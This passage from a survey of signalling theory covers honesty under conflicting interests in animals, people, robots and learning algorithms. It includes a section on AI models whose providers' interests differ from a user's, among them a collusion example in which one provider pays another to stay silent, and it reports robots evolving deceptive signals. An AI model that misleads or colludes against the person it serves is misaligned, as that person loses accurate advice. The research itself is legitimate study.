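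The proof undermines Zahavi's claim as a general law but leaves open which costs real animals face. Lachmann and colleagues point out that if begging is costly mainly because it attracts predators, the cost may be the same for hungry and well-fed chicks, and honest begging will then be costly. Measuring the costs that honest signallers bear cannot settle why they are honest. Researchers have to alter signals experimentally and see what happens to exaggerators. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, go further and argue that biologists should abandon the handicap principle, partly because decades of fieldwork have produced no unambiguous support for it.

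Some penalties for lying come from the liar's own body and others from the receiver. A peahen cannot check a male's genetic quality before she mates, so exaggeration itself has to be costly for the male. Sparrows signal fighting ability with a dark throat patch that costs almost nothing to grow, and other sparrows can test the claim by starting a fight. Human listeners impose similar penalties. A buyer who was promised 30 miles per gallon and gets 20 may sue the dealer, but a buyer who was promised 10 and gets 20 has no reason to complain, even though the claim was just as false. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expect free signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere.

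### How often a receiver must catch lies

Suppose a successful lie is worth g. The receiver catches it with probability q, in which case the liar gets no gain and loses L. The expected payoff from lying is (1 − q)g − qL, so lying does not pay when

q ≥ g/(g + L)

With g = 1 and L = 4, catching 20 per cent of lies is enough. If L is 0, the receiver has to catch every lie. If liars keep their gain even when caught, the required share rises to g/L, which is 25 per cent in the first example.

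By the same rule, when L = 4, honesty survives a gain from lying of up to 1 if the receiver catches 20 per cent of lies, up to 4 at 50 per cent and up to 36 at 90 per cent.

False accusations weaken the check. If the receiver also punishes honest senders with probability f, they lose fL per report on average, and the required detection rate rises to (g + fL)/(g + L). With f at 5 per cent, it is 24 per cent instead of 20. Raising L to 99 would lower it to about 6 per cent, but honest senders would then lose almost 5 per report, far more than they could gain by lying. Sparrows face the same problem if they often misread each other's patches, because birds with honest patches then get into harmful fights.

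Some receivers cannot fine a liar and can only choose their own action. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, puts such a receiver in Crawford and Sobel's game. If Sally lies, Rayco detects the lie with probability q but does not learn the truth. It can then set any level between 0 and 1, and only the fear of a bad level deters Sally from lying.

Under full honesty, Sally's level is b below the one she wants. If b = 0.12 and her ability is 0, she might claim 0.20. If Rayco caught her and set level 0, that would not punish her, because she would have got level 0 by telling the truth. To deter small claims like this, Rayco has to respond with a level that is much too high.

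Let Y be the level Rayco sets after catching a false claim of m. The Sally most tempted to make that claim is usually the one whose target equals the average of the two possible outcomes, m and Y. Her expected loss from lying is the variance of those outcomes, and her loss from honesty is b², so she stays honest if

q(1 − q)(Y − m)² ≥ b²

The table gives the detection rates at which full honesty is an equilibrium, found by checking every possible claim. It leaves out a detection rate of 100%. In that case full honesty is an equilibrium at any bias, because Rayco can give every liar level 0, so no lie does better than the truth.

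| Bias b | Variance removed by cheap talk | Lowest detection rate for full honesty | Highest rate below certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 84% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| 0.12 | 58% | 6% | 97% |
| 0.20 | 27% | 20% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Balbuzanov proves that full honesty is impossible above a bias of 0.25 unless detection is certain. Imperfect detection without outside penalties therefore raises the limit for full honesty from 0 to 0.25.

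The upper limits arise because, when detection is very good, Sally can benefit from telling a lie that she expects to be caught. Suppose the detection rate is 99 per cent, her ability is 0.87, and Rayco responds with level 1 if a claim of 0.20 is found to be false. She can claim 0.20 and almost certainly get level 1, which is only 0.01 above her target. If senders may also make vague claims, such as "between 0.2 and 0.4", full honesty is possible at every sufficiently high detection rate.

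These equilibria require Rayco to react implausibly to some lies, for example by treating a person caught claiming 0.20 as though her ability were 1. The low rates in the table show what is possible but may overstate what a real receiver could achieve. Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas suggested in an early version of their 2018 working paper on the same problem that lies can be detected because liars have limited memory and contradict themselves.

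Better detection can also leave the receiver no better off. Ederer and Min, in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*, study senders who can commit in advance to a rule for what they will report. In their example, politicians want voters to support a war. Suppose the war has a 30 per cent chance of being a good idea, and voters support it if they think the chance is at least 50 per cent. Without detection, the politicians can call a bad war good 43 per cent of the time and still win support. If voters catch 30 per cent of lies, they have more reason to believe a claim they haven't caught as a lie, so the politicians lie about a bad war 61 per cent of the time. Just as many lies succeed, and both sides' payoffs stay the same. Voters begin to gain only when they catch more than 57 per cent of lies, because by then the politicians already lie about every bad war and cannot lie more often.

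When each inspection has a cost, the receiver has no reason to inspect if senders never lie, but senders gain from lying if the receiver never inspects. *Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* analyses this case. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders in the highest states make precise, true claims. Senders in the lowest states copy them, and the receiver inspects these precise claims at random. Senders in between make a vague claim that the receiver never inspects.

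### When the sender can prove the truth

Sometimes the sender can supply the check herself. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that a sender who can prove the state may end up revealing everything if she can hide it but not lie about it.

Suppose Sally wants the highest job level she can get and can prove her ability for free. If everyone stays silent, Rayco sets level 0.50, so anyone with ability above 0.50 gains by showing proof. The average ability of those still silent is then 0.25, so everyone above 0.25 also shows proof. This repeats until only a person of ability 0 has nothing to gain from showing proof. Economists call this unravelling. Sally's wish to look as able as possible leads her to reveal her ability here, though it would make cheap talk from her uninformative.

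The result requires that every sender can prove her own state, that preferences have enough structure, as Kartik notes, and that Rayco treats silence with suspicion. If proof costs 0.10 and Sally's payoff is her job level minus any proof cost, people with an ability below 0.20 stay silent. Rayco gives silent people level 0.10, so someone at 0.20 gets 0.10 by staying silent and the same 0.20 − 0.10 by proving her ability.

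Rayco must also know that Sally has proof to show. If half of all applicants have none, silence no longer shows that an applicant has low ability. Applicants with proof hide it whenever their ability is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, because Rayco cannot distinguish them from applicants without proof.

### Asking a second adviser

Suppose two advisers both know the state, report at the same time, and want an action that is higher than the receiver's ideal by b. The receiver can follow the lower report. If one adviser tells the truth, the other cannot raise the action by exaggerating and does not want to lower it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium however large b is.

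Honest reporting by two advisers is also easy to upset. If the receiver acts on the lower report and both advisers add b to the truth, each gets exactly the action they want. Once the receiver expects this, the two are no more useful than a single adviser with bias b. The economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that when two advisers speak in turn and are biased in the same direction, the receiver does as well by consulting only the less biased one. A second adviser does help if the biases are opposed.

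When two advisers with opposed biases report at the same time, the receiver can sometimes learn the true state. If their reports differ, the receiver cannot tell who lied, so it needs an action that makes lying no better than honesty for either adviser. On a scale from 0 to 1, such an action exists for every pair of reports if the sizes of the two biases add up to at most 0.5. For example, advisers with biases of 0.25 and −0.25 can together reveal the state exactly, even though the receiver would learn nothing from either one alone.

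However, the receiver may have to respond drastically to tiny disagreements. If two advisers with biases of 0.20 and −0.20 report 0.51 and 0.50, the receiver would have to choose an action below 0.11 or above 0.90. An adviser who misjudged the state by 0.01 would trigger this response, so the equilibrium is a poor guide to situations where advisers make mistakes.

In 2002, Marco Battaglini found a more natural arrangement for decisions with several dimensions. If one adviser is biased only about a project's budget and the other only about its deadline, the receiver can ask the first about the deadline and the second about the budget. Neither then has a reason to lie, however large the biases. More generally, the receiver asks each adviser about the aspect of the decision on which that adviser's interests agree with the receiver's. This works as long as the advisers' biases point along different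 lines.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply a related idea to a person who consults several AI models, none of which shares her goals. The models' providers commit in advance to how their models will converse, so this is not cheap talk. Let u be the user's payoff for each combination of action and state, and let U₁ to Uₙ be the providers' payoffs. The condition is that some weighted combination of the providers' payoffs comes close to hers in every case:

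w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ + c ≈ u

The weights cannot be negative, and c is a constant. In the paper's example, a doctor consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each company cares about the patient but also wants to sell its own drug. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, exactly one company makes the sale, so the average of the companies' payoffs is the patient's benefit plus a constant.

If the doctor chose worse treatments than she would with full information, this average would be lower than it could be. At least one company would then gain from her knowing the best treatment, and it could have its model tell her. So in every equilibrium she does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, provided such a model could have led her to the best action. If she instead tests all the models and uses only the best one, a similar guarantee holds without that condition.

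The condition fails when all the providers are biased in the same direction. If every company also profited from any prescription at all, no weighting would remove the shared preference for prescribing something over recommending rest. Collina and colleagues tested how easily the condition holds. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for a human, and under up to 100 rephrasings of it. The best weighted combination of the rephrased versions came substantially closer to the original's judgements than any single version did. This test was favourable, because errors from rephrasing a single prompt are likely to scatter in different directions. A more realistic test using people's answers to opinion polls gave a similar result across a wide range of questions.

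The guarantee also assumes that the providers compete, and the paper's appendix shows that the condition on payoffs is not enough without competition. Suppose that when the user is misled, one provider gains 2, another loses 1.3 and the user loses 0.2. The condition holds with weights of one third and two thirds, since 2/3 − 2.6/3 = −0.2, so the second provider would normally reveal the truth. But if the two colluded, the first could pay the second 1.5 to stay silent, and both would be better off. Such a payment could not work in the doctor's case, because one company's extra sale is another's lost sale and worse treatment lowers the companies' combined payoff. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which studies a single misaligned sender, cautions that broad claims about equilibria with several senders are delicate.

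### Meeting again

Repeated meetings can supply the penalty that a single conversation lacks. Suppose honest communication is worth v to the sender at each meeting, a lie brings an extra g once, and the receiver discovers the lie afterwards and never listens again. If the two meet again with probability w each time, lying does not pay when

g ≤ vw/(1 − w)

With g = 1 and v = 0.25, w must be at least 0.8. The right-hand side has the same role as L in the detection rule, and the receiver imposes it simply by no longer listening.

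*Cheap talk when interests conflict* (Silk, Kaldor and Boyd, 2000) shows that repeated interaction allows low-cost signals to evolve even when the parties' interests conflict and they have no shared interest in coordinating. It also reports that female rhesus macaques use honest, low-cost calls to ease interactions in which their interests conflict. Repeated interaction can also restrain a sender whose motives are unknown, because a lie may reveal them.

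Models of this kind usually assume that the receiver eventually finds out whether a signal was true, but a parent bird may never learn whether a begging chick was really hungry. Rich and Zollman (2015), in *Honesty through repeated interactions*, show that begging can stay honest even then. In their version of the Sir Philip Sidney game, the parent tracks only how often a chick begs and stops responding to a chick that begs more often than the average chick is needy.

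If chicks are needy 40 per cent of the time and a parent tolerates begging only that often, a chick does best to beg only when it is needy, because food is worth more to it then. Begging is then honest and cost-free, even at levels of relatedness where cost-free signals would fail in a single meeting. If the parent tolerated begging half the time, chicks would also beg on a sixth of the occasions when they were healthy. If it tolerated begging only 30 per cent of the time, it would miss a quarter of the occasions when they were needy.

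The rule requires the parent to know how often chicks are needy and to recognise each chick. It would also penalise a sick chick that really was hungry more often than others. Rich and Zollman suggest testing it by making chicks appear to beg far more than usual, since most experiments stay within the normal range. In nature, common cuckoo chicks call more often than the chicks of their reed warbler hosts, and the warblers respond by feeding them, which is evidence against the rule as a universal explanation.

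## Do people, animals and robots signal less honestly as conflict grows?

Researchers can test these models by varying the conflict of interest between sender and receiver and measuring how much information reaches the receiver. In experiments with people, they vary the conflict by changing monetary payoffs. With robots and bacteria, they change which individuals are grouped together. With wild birds, they usually have to compare species in which the conflict already differs, but those species also differ in many other ways.

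### People playing Crawford and Sobel's game

Laboratory versions of the game use a few whole numbers as states instead of a continuous scale. Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, used four states and let senders name a single number or a range. As the researchers moved senders' and receivers' preferences further apart, receivers' actions matched the state less often.

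Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, used five states and nine actions, so that receivers could also choose a value between two states. Senders could name any combination of states. They again revealed less as the bias rose, but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on the messages more than they would in that equilibrium. This *over-communication*, as economists call it, occurred even at biases where the only equilibrium is babbling.

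Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, note that Cai and Wang's senders exaggerated, choosing the highest message 57 per cent of the time when the bias was large, and that high messages were less informative than low ones. They also cite these experiments as evidence that inflated messages deceive some receivers. This deception may be why average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium prediction despite the extra information.

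In 2010 Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer tracked senders' eye movements in a version of the sender-receiver game with five states, five messages and five actions. Hsieh and Wang repeated the experiment without eye-tracking, with 118 students in Taiwan (*Cheap Talk Games*, 2016). Both players knew the bias b, which was 0, 1 or 2. If the state was s and the receiver chose action a, the receiver earned 110 − 20|s − a|^1.4 points and the sender earned 110 − 20|s + b − a|^1.4. A receiver who matched the state earned 110, and one who missed by two steps earned 57.

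With no bias, senders misreported the state in 8 of 245 rounds and receivers departed from the message in 4. With a bias of 1, messages were most often one or two steps too high. With a bias of 2, they came closer to babbling, in which every sender says "5". But senders rarely said "5" when the state was 1 or 2, so the message still carried some information. Receivers who saw "5" chose 3.4 on average, whereas they would have chosen 3 under babbling.

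### Why people over-communicate

People may think only a few steps ahead. In a *level-k* model, a level-0 sender tells the truth and a level-0 receiver believes it. A level-1 sender expects the receiver to believe her, so she reports whatever would lead him to take the action she wants. A level-1 receiver expects this and corrects for it. A level-2 sender expects the correction and exaggerates further, and so on.

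With a bias of 1, a level-1 sender in states 1 to 5 says 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. Only the two highest states share a message, so a receiver who knows her rule can still identify the other three. A level-2 sender says 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. A level-3 sender says 4, 5, 5, 5 and 5, which is what the equilibrium predicts. With each further step of reasoning, the sender says 5 in more states, and a larger bias means this takes fewer steps.

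The next table shows the correlation and mutual information between state and action when the sender and receiver reason to the same level. Both measures follow from the strategies that Hsieh and Wang list.

| Level of both parties | Correlation, bias 1 | Bits, bias 1 | Correlation, bias 2 | Bits, bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (truth and trust) | 1.00 | 2.32 | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.92 | 0.89 | 1.37 |
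| 2 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 3 (equilibrium) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

A mixture of people at these levels would produce both main findings, that messages carry less information as the bias rises and that the amount stays above the equilibrium level at each bias.

In a game with five states, Hsieh and Wang classified 12 to 14 per cent of senders as level 0 and 39 per cent as level 1. The same students then played a simpler game with three states, and their behaviour was closer to equilibrium. The share at level 1 fell to 25 per cent, and more senders reached level 2. Hsieh and Wang conclude that people reason further when the game is simpler. But every student played the five-state game first, so practice could also explain the change.

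Senders who over-communicate are not necessarily making a mistake. Against the receivers in this experiment, a sender with a bias of 1 did best by saying 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 in states 1 to 5, which conveys almost twice as much information as the equilibrium messages. A sender with a bias of 2 did best by always saying 5, but in states 1 and 2 she lost little by saying something else. When receivers are partly credulous, a sender has less reason to exaggerate as much as the equilibrium requires.

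Ottaviani and Squintani adapt Ottaviani's model of a partly credulous audience to a scale with a highest possible message. In the uniform-quadratic game with a bias of 0.12 and half the receivers credulous, the sender reveals every state below 0.71 exactly to sophisticated receivers and pools the states above it. Even with a bias of 0.25, when an audience made up only of sophisticated receivers would learn nothing, she reveals every state below 0.40. This fits the finding that low messages are more informative than high ones. Teaching credulous people to distrust biased advice can therefore reduce the information that everyone receives.

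A dislike of lying could have a similar effect, since low states also separate and high states pool in Kartik's model of lying costs. Hsieh and Wang cite a 2005 experiment in which Uri Gneezy found that senders lied more when they had more to gain or the receiver had less to lose. A purely selfish sender would ignore the receiver's loss, but a sender who cared about it might dislike causing harm rather than lying itself. The share of truth-tellers was about the same in Hsieh and Wang's two games, as one would expect if a minority refuses to lie. Most senders lied, though by less than the equilibrium predicts. Limited reasoning explains this directly, but a mild dislike of lying could also produce it.

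### Signals with no agreed meaning

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, gave 196 students in Budapest arbitrary symbols, such as a circle or a pair of brackets, instead of messages with an obvious literal meaning, such as "4". Signallers had high or low quality, and all wanted a receiver to grant them a prize of 1,200 forints. The receiver won the same amount by granting the prize to a high-quality signaller or refusing it to a low-quality one. Low-quality signallers therefore always wanted a prize that receivers wanted to deny them, so the conflict was the same in every treatment.

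The researchers varied the prices of the two signals. In some treatments, both cost the same. In others, the stronger signal cost everyone 1,500 forints more than the weaker one. In the rest, it cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints more but high-quality signallers only 200 more. Separately, the researchers varied whether high-quality signallers paid 100 forints to send the stronger signal, sent it for free or received 100 forints for sending it.

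| Extra price of the stronger signal | Signals that matched the sender's quality | Correct decisions by receivers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 for everybody | 56% | 52% |
| 1,500 for low quality, 200 for high quality | 71% | 58% |

Honesty depended on the difference between the two types in the extra price of signalling, but not significantly on whether honest senders lost or gained by signalling. The rate of honesty was 60 per cent when honest senders paid to signal, 57 per cent when the signal was free and 59 per cent when they received money for it. This supports the argument that potential costs to liars keep signals honest, whatever honest senders pay.

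In the treatments in the last row, a low-quality signaller who sent the stronger signal would pay 1,500 forints extra for a prize of 1,200, so full honesty is an equilibrium, but the students did not reach it. By the last rounds, more than 90 per cent of low-quality signallers sent the weaker signal, but only about 65 per cent of high-quality signallers sent the stronger one. Receivers granted the prize after 80 per cent of stronger signals and 36 per cent of weaker ones. At those rates, high-quality signallers who sent the weaker signal earned about 330 forints less on average than those who sent the stronger one.

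These students communicated less than the equilibrium allows, whereas Cai and Wang's subjects communicated more. When both symbols cost the same, receivers did no better than chance. Over-communication may therefore depend on messages that already have a literal meaning, because without one a sender can't tell the truth and a receiver can't take the message at face value. The two kinds of experiment also differ in payoffs and number of states, so the comparison is only suggestive.

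Számadó and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory test of hybrid equilibria by Hannah Rubin and colleagues, in which players with conflicting interests still developed partly informative signalling. Because the control group had fully aligned interests, the test does not separate the effect of the signal's cost from the effect of the trade-offs that senders faced.

Polnaszek and Stephens (2014), in *Why not lie? Costs enforce honesty in an experimental signalling game*, tested whether costs keep signals honest by having blue jays play a signalling game in the laboratory. Honesty persisted when signals were costly but disappeared when the cost was low. Because the researchers imposed the costs, the experiment shows that costs can keep animals honest, but not that natural signals carry such costs.

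### Robots and bacteria that evolve signals

Students and jays come to the laboratory with existing habits. Robots can start with no signalling system and evolve one, and researchers can control how closely related the sender and receiver are for hundreds of generations.

In *Evolutionary conditions for the emergence of communication in robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) put groups of robots in an arena with food and poison that looked alike from a distance. Each robot could switch on a blue light that the others could see. The researchers bred each new generation from the control programs of successful robots, with random changes. Useful signals evolved readily when the robots in a group were genetically similar and when selection acted on whole groups. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, deceptive signalling evolved and the groups performed worse.

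In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied robots that competed for food and at first flashed their lights at random. As the robots became better at finding food, they gathered around it, so the light was brightest there and guided competitors to it. Selection then favoured robots that gave away less information, but the amount settled at a low level above zero.

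Some informative signalling survived among the robots because selection against it weakened as it declined. When light was a strong clue to where the food was, a robot that stayed dark near food kept many competitors away. Once light became a poor clue, staying dark brought almost no advantage, and random mutation restored informative behaviour as fast as selection removed it. In a hybrid equilibrium, by contrast, incentives keep some information in the signals.

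In *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (2011), the same three researchers compared populations with different degrees of relatedness within groups. After 500 generations, signals were more reliable where relatedness was higher. Highly related robots' light showed where the food was, while unrelated robots' signals were unreliable. How often robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were.

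*Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (Popat, Pollitt and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment with living cells. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* releases a signal molecule whose concentration rises as cells become crowded. At high concentrations, the cells produce enzymes that digest protein around them, and neighbouring cells share the resulting food. A cell that neither signals nor responds saves energy and materials but still eats what the others digest.

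The researchers divided each population into ten groups and founded every group from one, two or ten clones. After a day of growth they mixed the groups and picked new founders. Over 20 rounds, or about 120 generations, signalling rose above its original level in groups with one founder, where relatedness was highest. It did not change significantly with two founders, and it fell with ten. Cells from the low-relatedness populations also responded less when the researchers added synthetic signal.

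Founding groups from more clones also raises the effective population size, which makes natural selection more efficient. If selection had opposed signalling in every treatment, signalling would have declined fastest in the low-relatedness groups for that reason alone. Popat and colleagues rule out this explanation because signalling increased in the high-relatedness groups.

Conflict led these bacteria to signal less and respond less to signals, but not to exaggerate. Theory had predicted that at intermediate relatedness, cells would send more signal while responding less themselves, so that their neighbours would do more of the work, but no such manipulators evolved. The strategy can benefit a cell. A mutant that neither signalled nor responded grew faster than ordinary cells in the same culture, and its advantage increased when the researchers added signal to make the ordinary cells produce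 more enzymes. Popat and colleagues suggest that the cell's chemistry prevented manipulation from evolving. A cell that responds to the signal also makes more of it, so the two traits cannot easily evolve in opposite directions.

### Comparing species of birds

Biologists cannot easily repeat such experiments with nestlings. They can move eggs between nests to make nestmates less related, but the chicks will still beg the way past selection favoured, unless they can detect the change. Researchers have instead compared species to study how begging evolved.

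*Begging intensity of nestling birds varies with sibling relatedness* (Briskie, Naugler and Leech) found that nestlings begged more intensely in species whose nestmates were less closely related, for example because females mated with several males. This fits the theory, but the robots show that the amount of signalling is not always a guide to its reliability.

Caro, West and Griffin, in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, measured honesty more directly, as the correlation between chicks' begging and their need, using data from 60 species. Begging was less honest when chicks had siblings in the nest and when their parents were likely to breed again, because future siblings also compete for the parents' resources. It was also less honest when parents were likely to die or change partners, because future siblings would then be half-siblings.

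Oxford University's *Young birds less honest when competing against siblings* (2016) describes an analysis that drew on 108 studies. The most honest species tended to be long-lived seabirds that keep one mate, such as albatrosses and shearwaters. Dishonesty was most common in species such as blackbirds and great tits, which raise larger broods and tend to change mates. This method is limited because an albatross differs from a great tit in lifespan, diet and habitat as well as in family conflict.

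Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, accept that competition between siblings reduces honesty but dispute the finding about divorce. A chick shares half its genes with a full sibling and a quarter with a half-sibling. If its parents separate and both breed again, the chick gains two sets of half-siblings. Bebbington and Kingma argue that these two sets are worth as much to it as one set of full siblings, and that divorce therefore gives it no extra reason to exaggerate.

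They then repeated the analysis for 63 species, leaving out divorce and counting only the chance that both parents would survive. Honesty no longer differed between species with high and low parental survival (estimated difference in the correlation between begging and need −0.026, standard error 0.098). They also found that, in 44 species, pairs likely to stay together had smaller broods, so competition within the nest might explain the original pattern.

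Levin, Caro and colleagues (2019), in *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness*, reply that this argument counts chicks that would have hatched anyway. Natural selection acts on the difference that a chick's own behaviour makes. Suppose that a chick begs less and so saves each parent an amount of effort worth B to later offspring. If the parents stay together, their future chicks receive 2B and are related to it by 0.5, so its restraint is worth

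2B × 0.5 = B

If they separate, each parent passes B to a brood of half-siblings, and the restraint is worth

2B × 0.25 = 0.5B

Both parents may raise a full brood with their new partners, but the chick's restraint did not create those extra broods.

Levin and colleagues also model two breeding seasons with a probability d that the parents separate between them. Chicks in the first season evolve to take a share

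f = 8/(3(4 − d))

of their parents' resources, which rises from 67 per cent when no parents separate to 89 per cent when all do. The model treats a larger share as a stand-in for less honest begging and does not include signals.

Divorce could still leave chicks' incentives unchanged if parents were twice as successful with their new partners. In 15 species with suitable data, success rose by an average of only 37 per cent. Levin and colleagues add that the original analysis already controlled for brood size. In an exploratory analysis of 15 species that accounted for the benefits of divorce, the effect on honesty remained, though it was only just significant (p = 0.048).

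The reply justifies the use of divorce rates, but some doubt about the evidence remains. By the same accounting, the death of one parent should matter more than divorce, because the surviving parent passes on B to half-siblings and the chick's restraint is worth only 0.25B. Yet Bebbington and Kingma found no effect of parental survival on its own. Their estimate does not settle the matter, because it is compatible with a difference of about 0.2 in either direction. They also did not control for the chance that parents breed again. Surviving parents are more likely to produce full siblings, which should make begging more honest, but they are also more likely to breed again, which Caro and colleagues linked to less honest begging. These two effects could cancel out.

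The evidence that competition in the nest reduces honesty is stronger than the evidence that relatedness to future siblings increases it. Both sides accept the finding about nestmates, but the finding about half-siblings relies on a disputed measure and comes from largely the same species.

### How much begging tells a parent

Begging can be reliably correlated with a chick's hunger and still give parents little information about it. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) found that 32 of 33 earlier results linked hunger to more intense begging postures. They then used 934 feedings in 24 wild broods of spotless starlings to measure how much parents could learn from begging. Chicks that had waited longer for food begged sooner and stretched higher, but begging order and posture height together removed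 only 3.3 to 4.1 per cent of the uncertainty about how long a chick had waited.

In the laboratory, 19 per cent of displays included a full stretch when chicks had waited 30 minutes for food, 36 per cent when they had waited 60 minutes and 48 per cent when they had waited 90. A parent that saw a full stretch could therefore be about 47 per cent sure that the chick had waited 90 minutes, compared with 33 per cent before the display. Chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then relaxed, so intermediate postures did not reliably indicate intermediate hunger. Begging was best at separating very hungry chicks from recently fed ones.

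Redondo and Parejo-Pulido conclude that the results support pooling, or displays that mainly attract attention. Wild parents gave food an average of 3.8 seconds after entering the nest, too soon to have used all the information in a display that lasted about 13 seconds in the laboratory. They favoured chicks that begged first, heavier chicks and those in better positions. The results fit the prediction that free signals between parent and offspring will be coarse, but the study did not vary relatedness, so it cannot show that conflict makes them coarse. Time since the last meal is also only part of a chick's need.

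Begging seems to do little harm to chicks' health in this species. Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, took pairs of chicks from 29 nests and made one of each pair beg for 30 seconds longer in every trial. Both received the same food and heard the same recorded calls. After two days, the extra begging had no significant effect on any of 14 physiological markers, including measures of immunity and oxidative stress. Earlier studies that found harm had often stimulated the heavy beggars more than the other chicks, and the extra stimulation may itself have caused stress. The experiment did not test whether loud begging attracts predators or harms a chick's siblings, so these effects could still limit exaggeration.

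Parents' responses to begging also vary for reasons other than family conflict. Caro, Griffin and colleagues (2016) compared 143 bird species in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* and report that parents ignore begging in a quarter of the species studied. In some, they feed the largest chicks first even though smaller ones beg more. This variation correlates with the quality and predictability of the environment. When food is too scarce to raise the whole brood, a parent may gain more by feeding the chick most likely to survive than the hungriest one, so even an honest signal of hunger is of little use to it.

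## What do learning algorithms and language models say when given a biased payoff?

Programmers can give a software sender any payoff they like, whereas biologists cannot choose how far a nestling's interests differ from its parents'. Some researchers have an algorithm play the game many thousands of times, adjusting its messages according to the payoffs it receives. Others describe the payoff in a prompt to an already trained language model and record its reply, so the payoff affects the model only as part of the text it responds to.

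### Two algorithms learning together

In reinforcement learning, an agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that have earned it more reward. Early attempts to train competing agents to communicate this way had failed. Noukhovitch and colleagues, in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), varied a sender-receiver game between full cooperation and full competition. They found that communication was proportional to cooperation and could emerge even between agents that were partly in competition. They also distinguished communication from manipulation, since a message can change what a receiver does without benefiting the receiver.

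In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) had two independent learning algorithms play Crawford and Sobel's game. The algorithms had no memory of earlier rounds, which imitates anonymous encounters in a large population. Sender and receiver converged to equilibrium play, and the messages carried less information as the bias rose. Both results agree with the theory, although neither algorithm reasons about the other's incentives.

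### A receiver that always keeps up

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) paired a learning sender with a much more capable receiver. In their simulations, the state is one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The sender uses Q-learning, like the agents in Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's study, and occasionally sends a message at random. The receiver always knows how often the sender currently uses each message in each state, and responds to a message with the average state for that message. It cannot tell which messages are random experiments, and it does not try to influence what the sender learns. The researchers have in mind services such as a rental platform's daily price suggestions, where each host is one of many.

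Without a bias, babbling does not last. Suppose the sender chooses messages at random, so the receiver always responds with 0.5. If the sender then happens to send one message slightly more often in state 0.9, the receiver's response to that message rises slightly above 0.5. This response gives the sender a higher payoff in high states and a lower one in low states, so the sender uses the message more in high states and less in low ones. The receiver's response then rises further, and the message comes to indicate a high state.

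Calvano and colleagues prove that any code the sender settles on must reveal the middle state exactly and can group only neighbouring states. Adjacent groups can differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative code that fits these rules reveals the three middle states and puts the others into groups of two, three and four towards each end. Even this code removes 98 per cent of the variance, and this minimum approaches 100 per cent as the number of states grows. In 1,000 simulations that began with babbling, the final codes removed between 98.0 and 99.5 per cent.

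However, none of these simulations ended in full honesty, even when the sender started with it. The sender's random experiments pull the receiver's responses toward the middle of the scale. If a quarter of all messages are random, the receiver responds to the message for state 0.10 with 0.20, because the message might have come from any state. It responds to the message for state 0 with 0.125, which is closer to what a sender in state 0.10 wants. The sender therefore exaggerates, and states near the ends of the scale start to share messages. By the time the experiments become rare, the sender may be stuck with this code. When the researchers reduced the experimentation very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped the code and learned to reveal everything.

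### Why the code never settles under a bias

Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is a stable result of this learning process when the sender's bias towards higher actions is larger than half the gap between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 with 21 states. Below that level, full honesty can persist, as in Wolitzky's four-state example.

An equilibrium with a few intervals fails because it leaves some messages unused. In the continuous game with a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A learning sender still occasionally sends the unused messages by accident, equally often in every state, so the receiver responds to them with 0.5. That response is ideal for a sender in state 0.40, so the sender learns to use one of those messages deliberately in that state, and the equilibrium breaks down. Spreading each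 interval's reports evenly over several messages would leave none unused, but chance would make some messages slightly more common, and learning would amplify the difference.

The researchers simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2, and every run ended in a cycle. The highest states share one or more stable messages. Below a cutoff, the sender nearly reveals each state at any given moment, but the meanings of the messages keep changing.

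Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the receiver responds to one message with 0.20 and to another with 0.30. A sender in state 0.20 earns most from a response of 0.30, so it learns to send the second message. The receiver now gets that message in both states and lowers its response to 0.25. A sender in state 0.30 earns most from a response of 0.40, which is now even further away, so it moves to a higher message too. As all the states below the cutoff move up like this, the sender soon sends the message that once meant the lowest state only by accident, and the receiver's response to it rises to 0.5. Senders near the middle of the scale then adopt that message, lower states begin to imitate them, and the response to it starts to fall again. Calvano and colleagues call this pattern an escalator.

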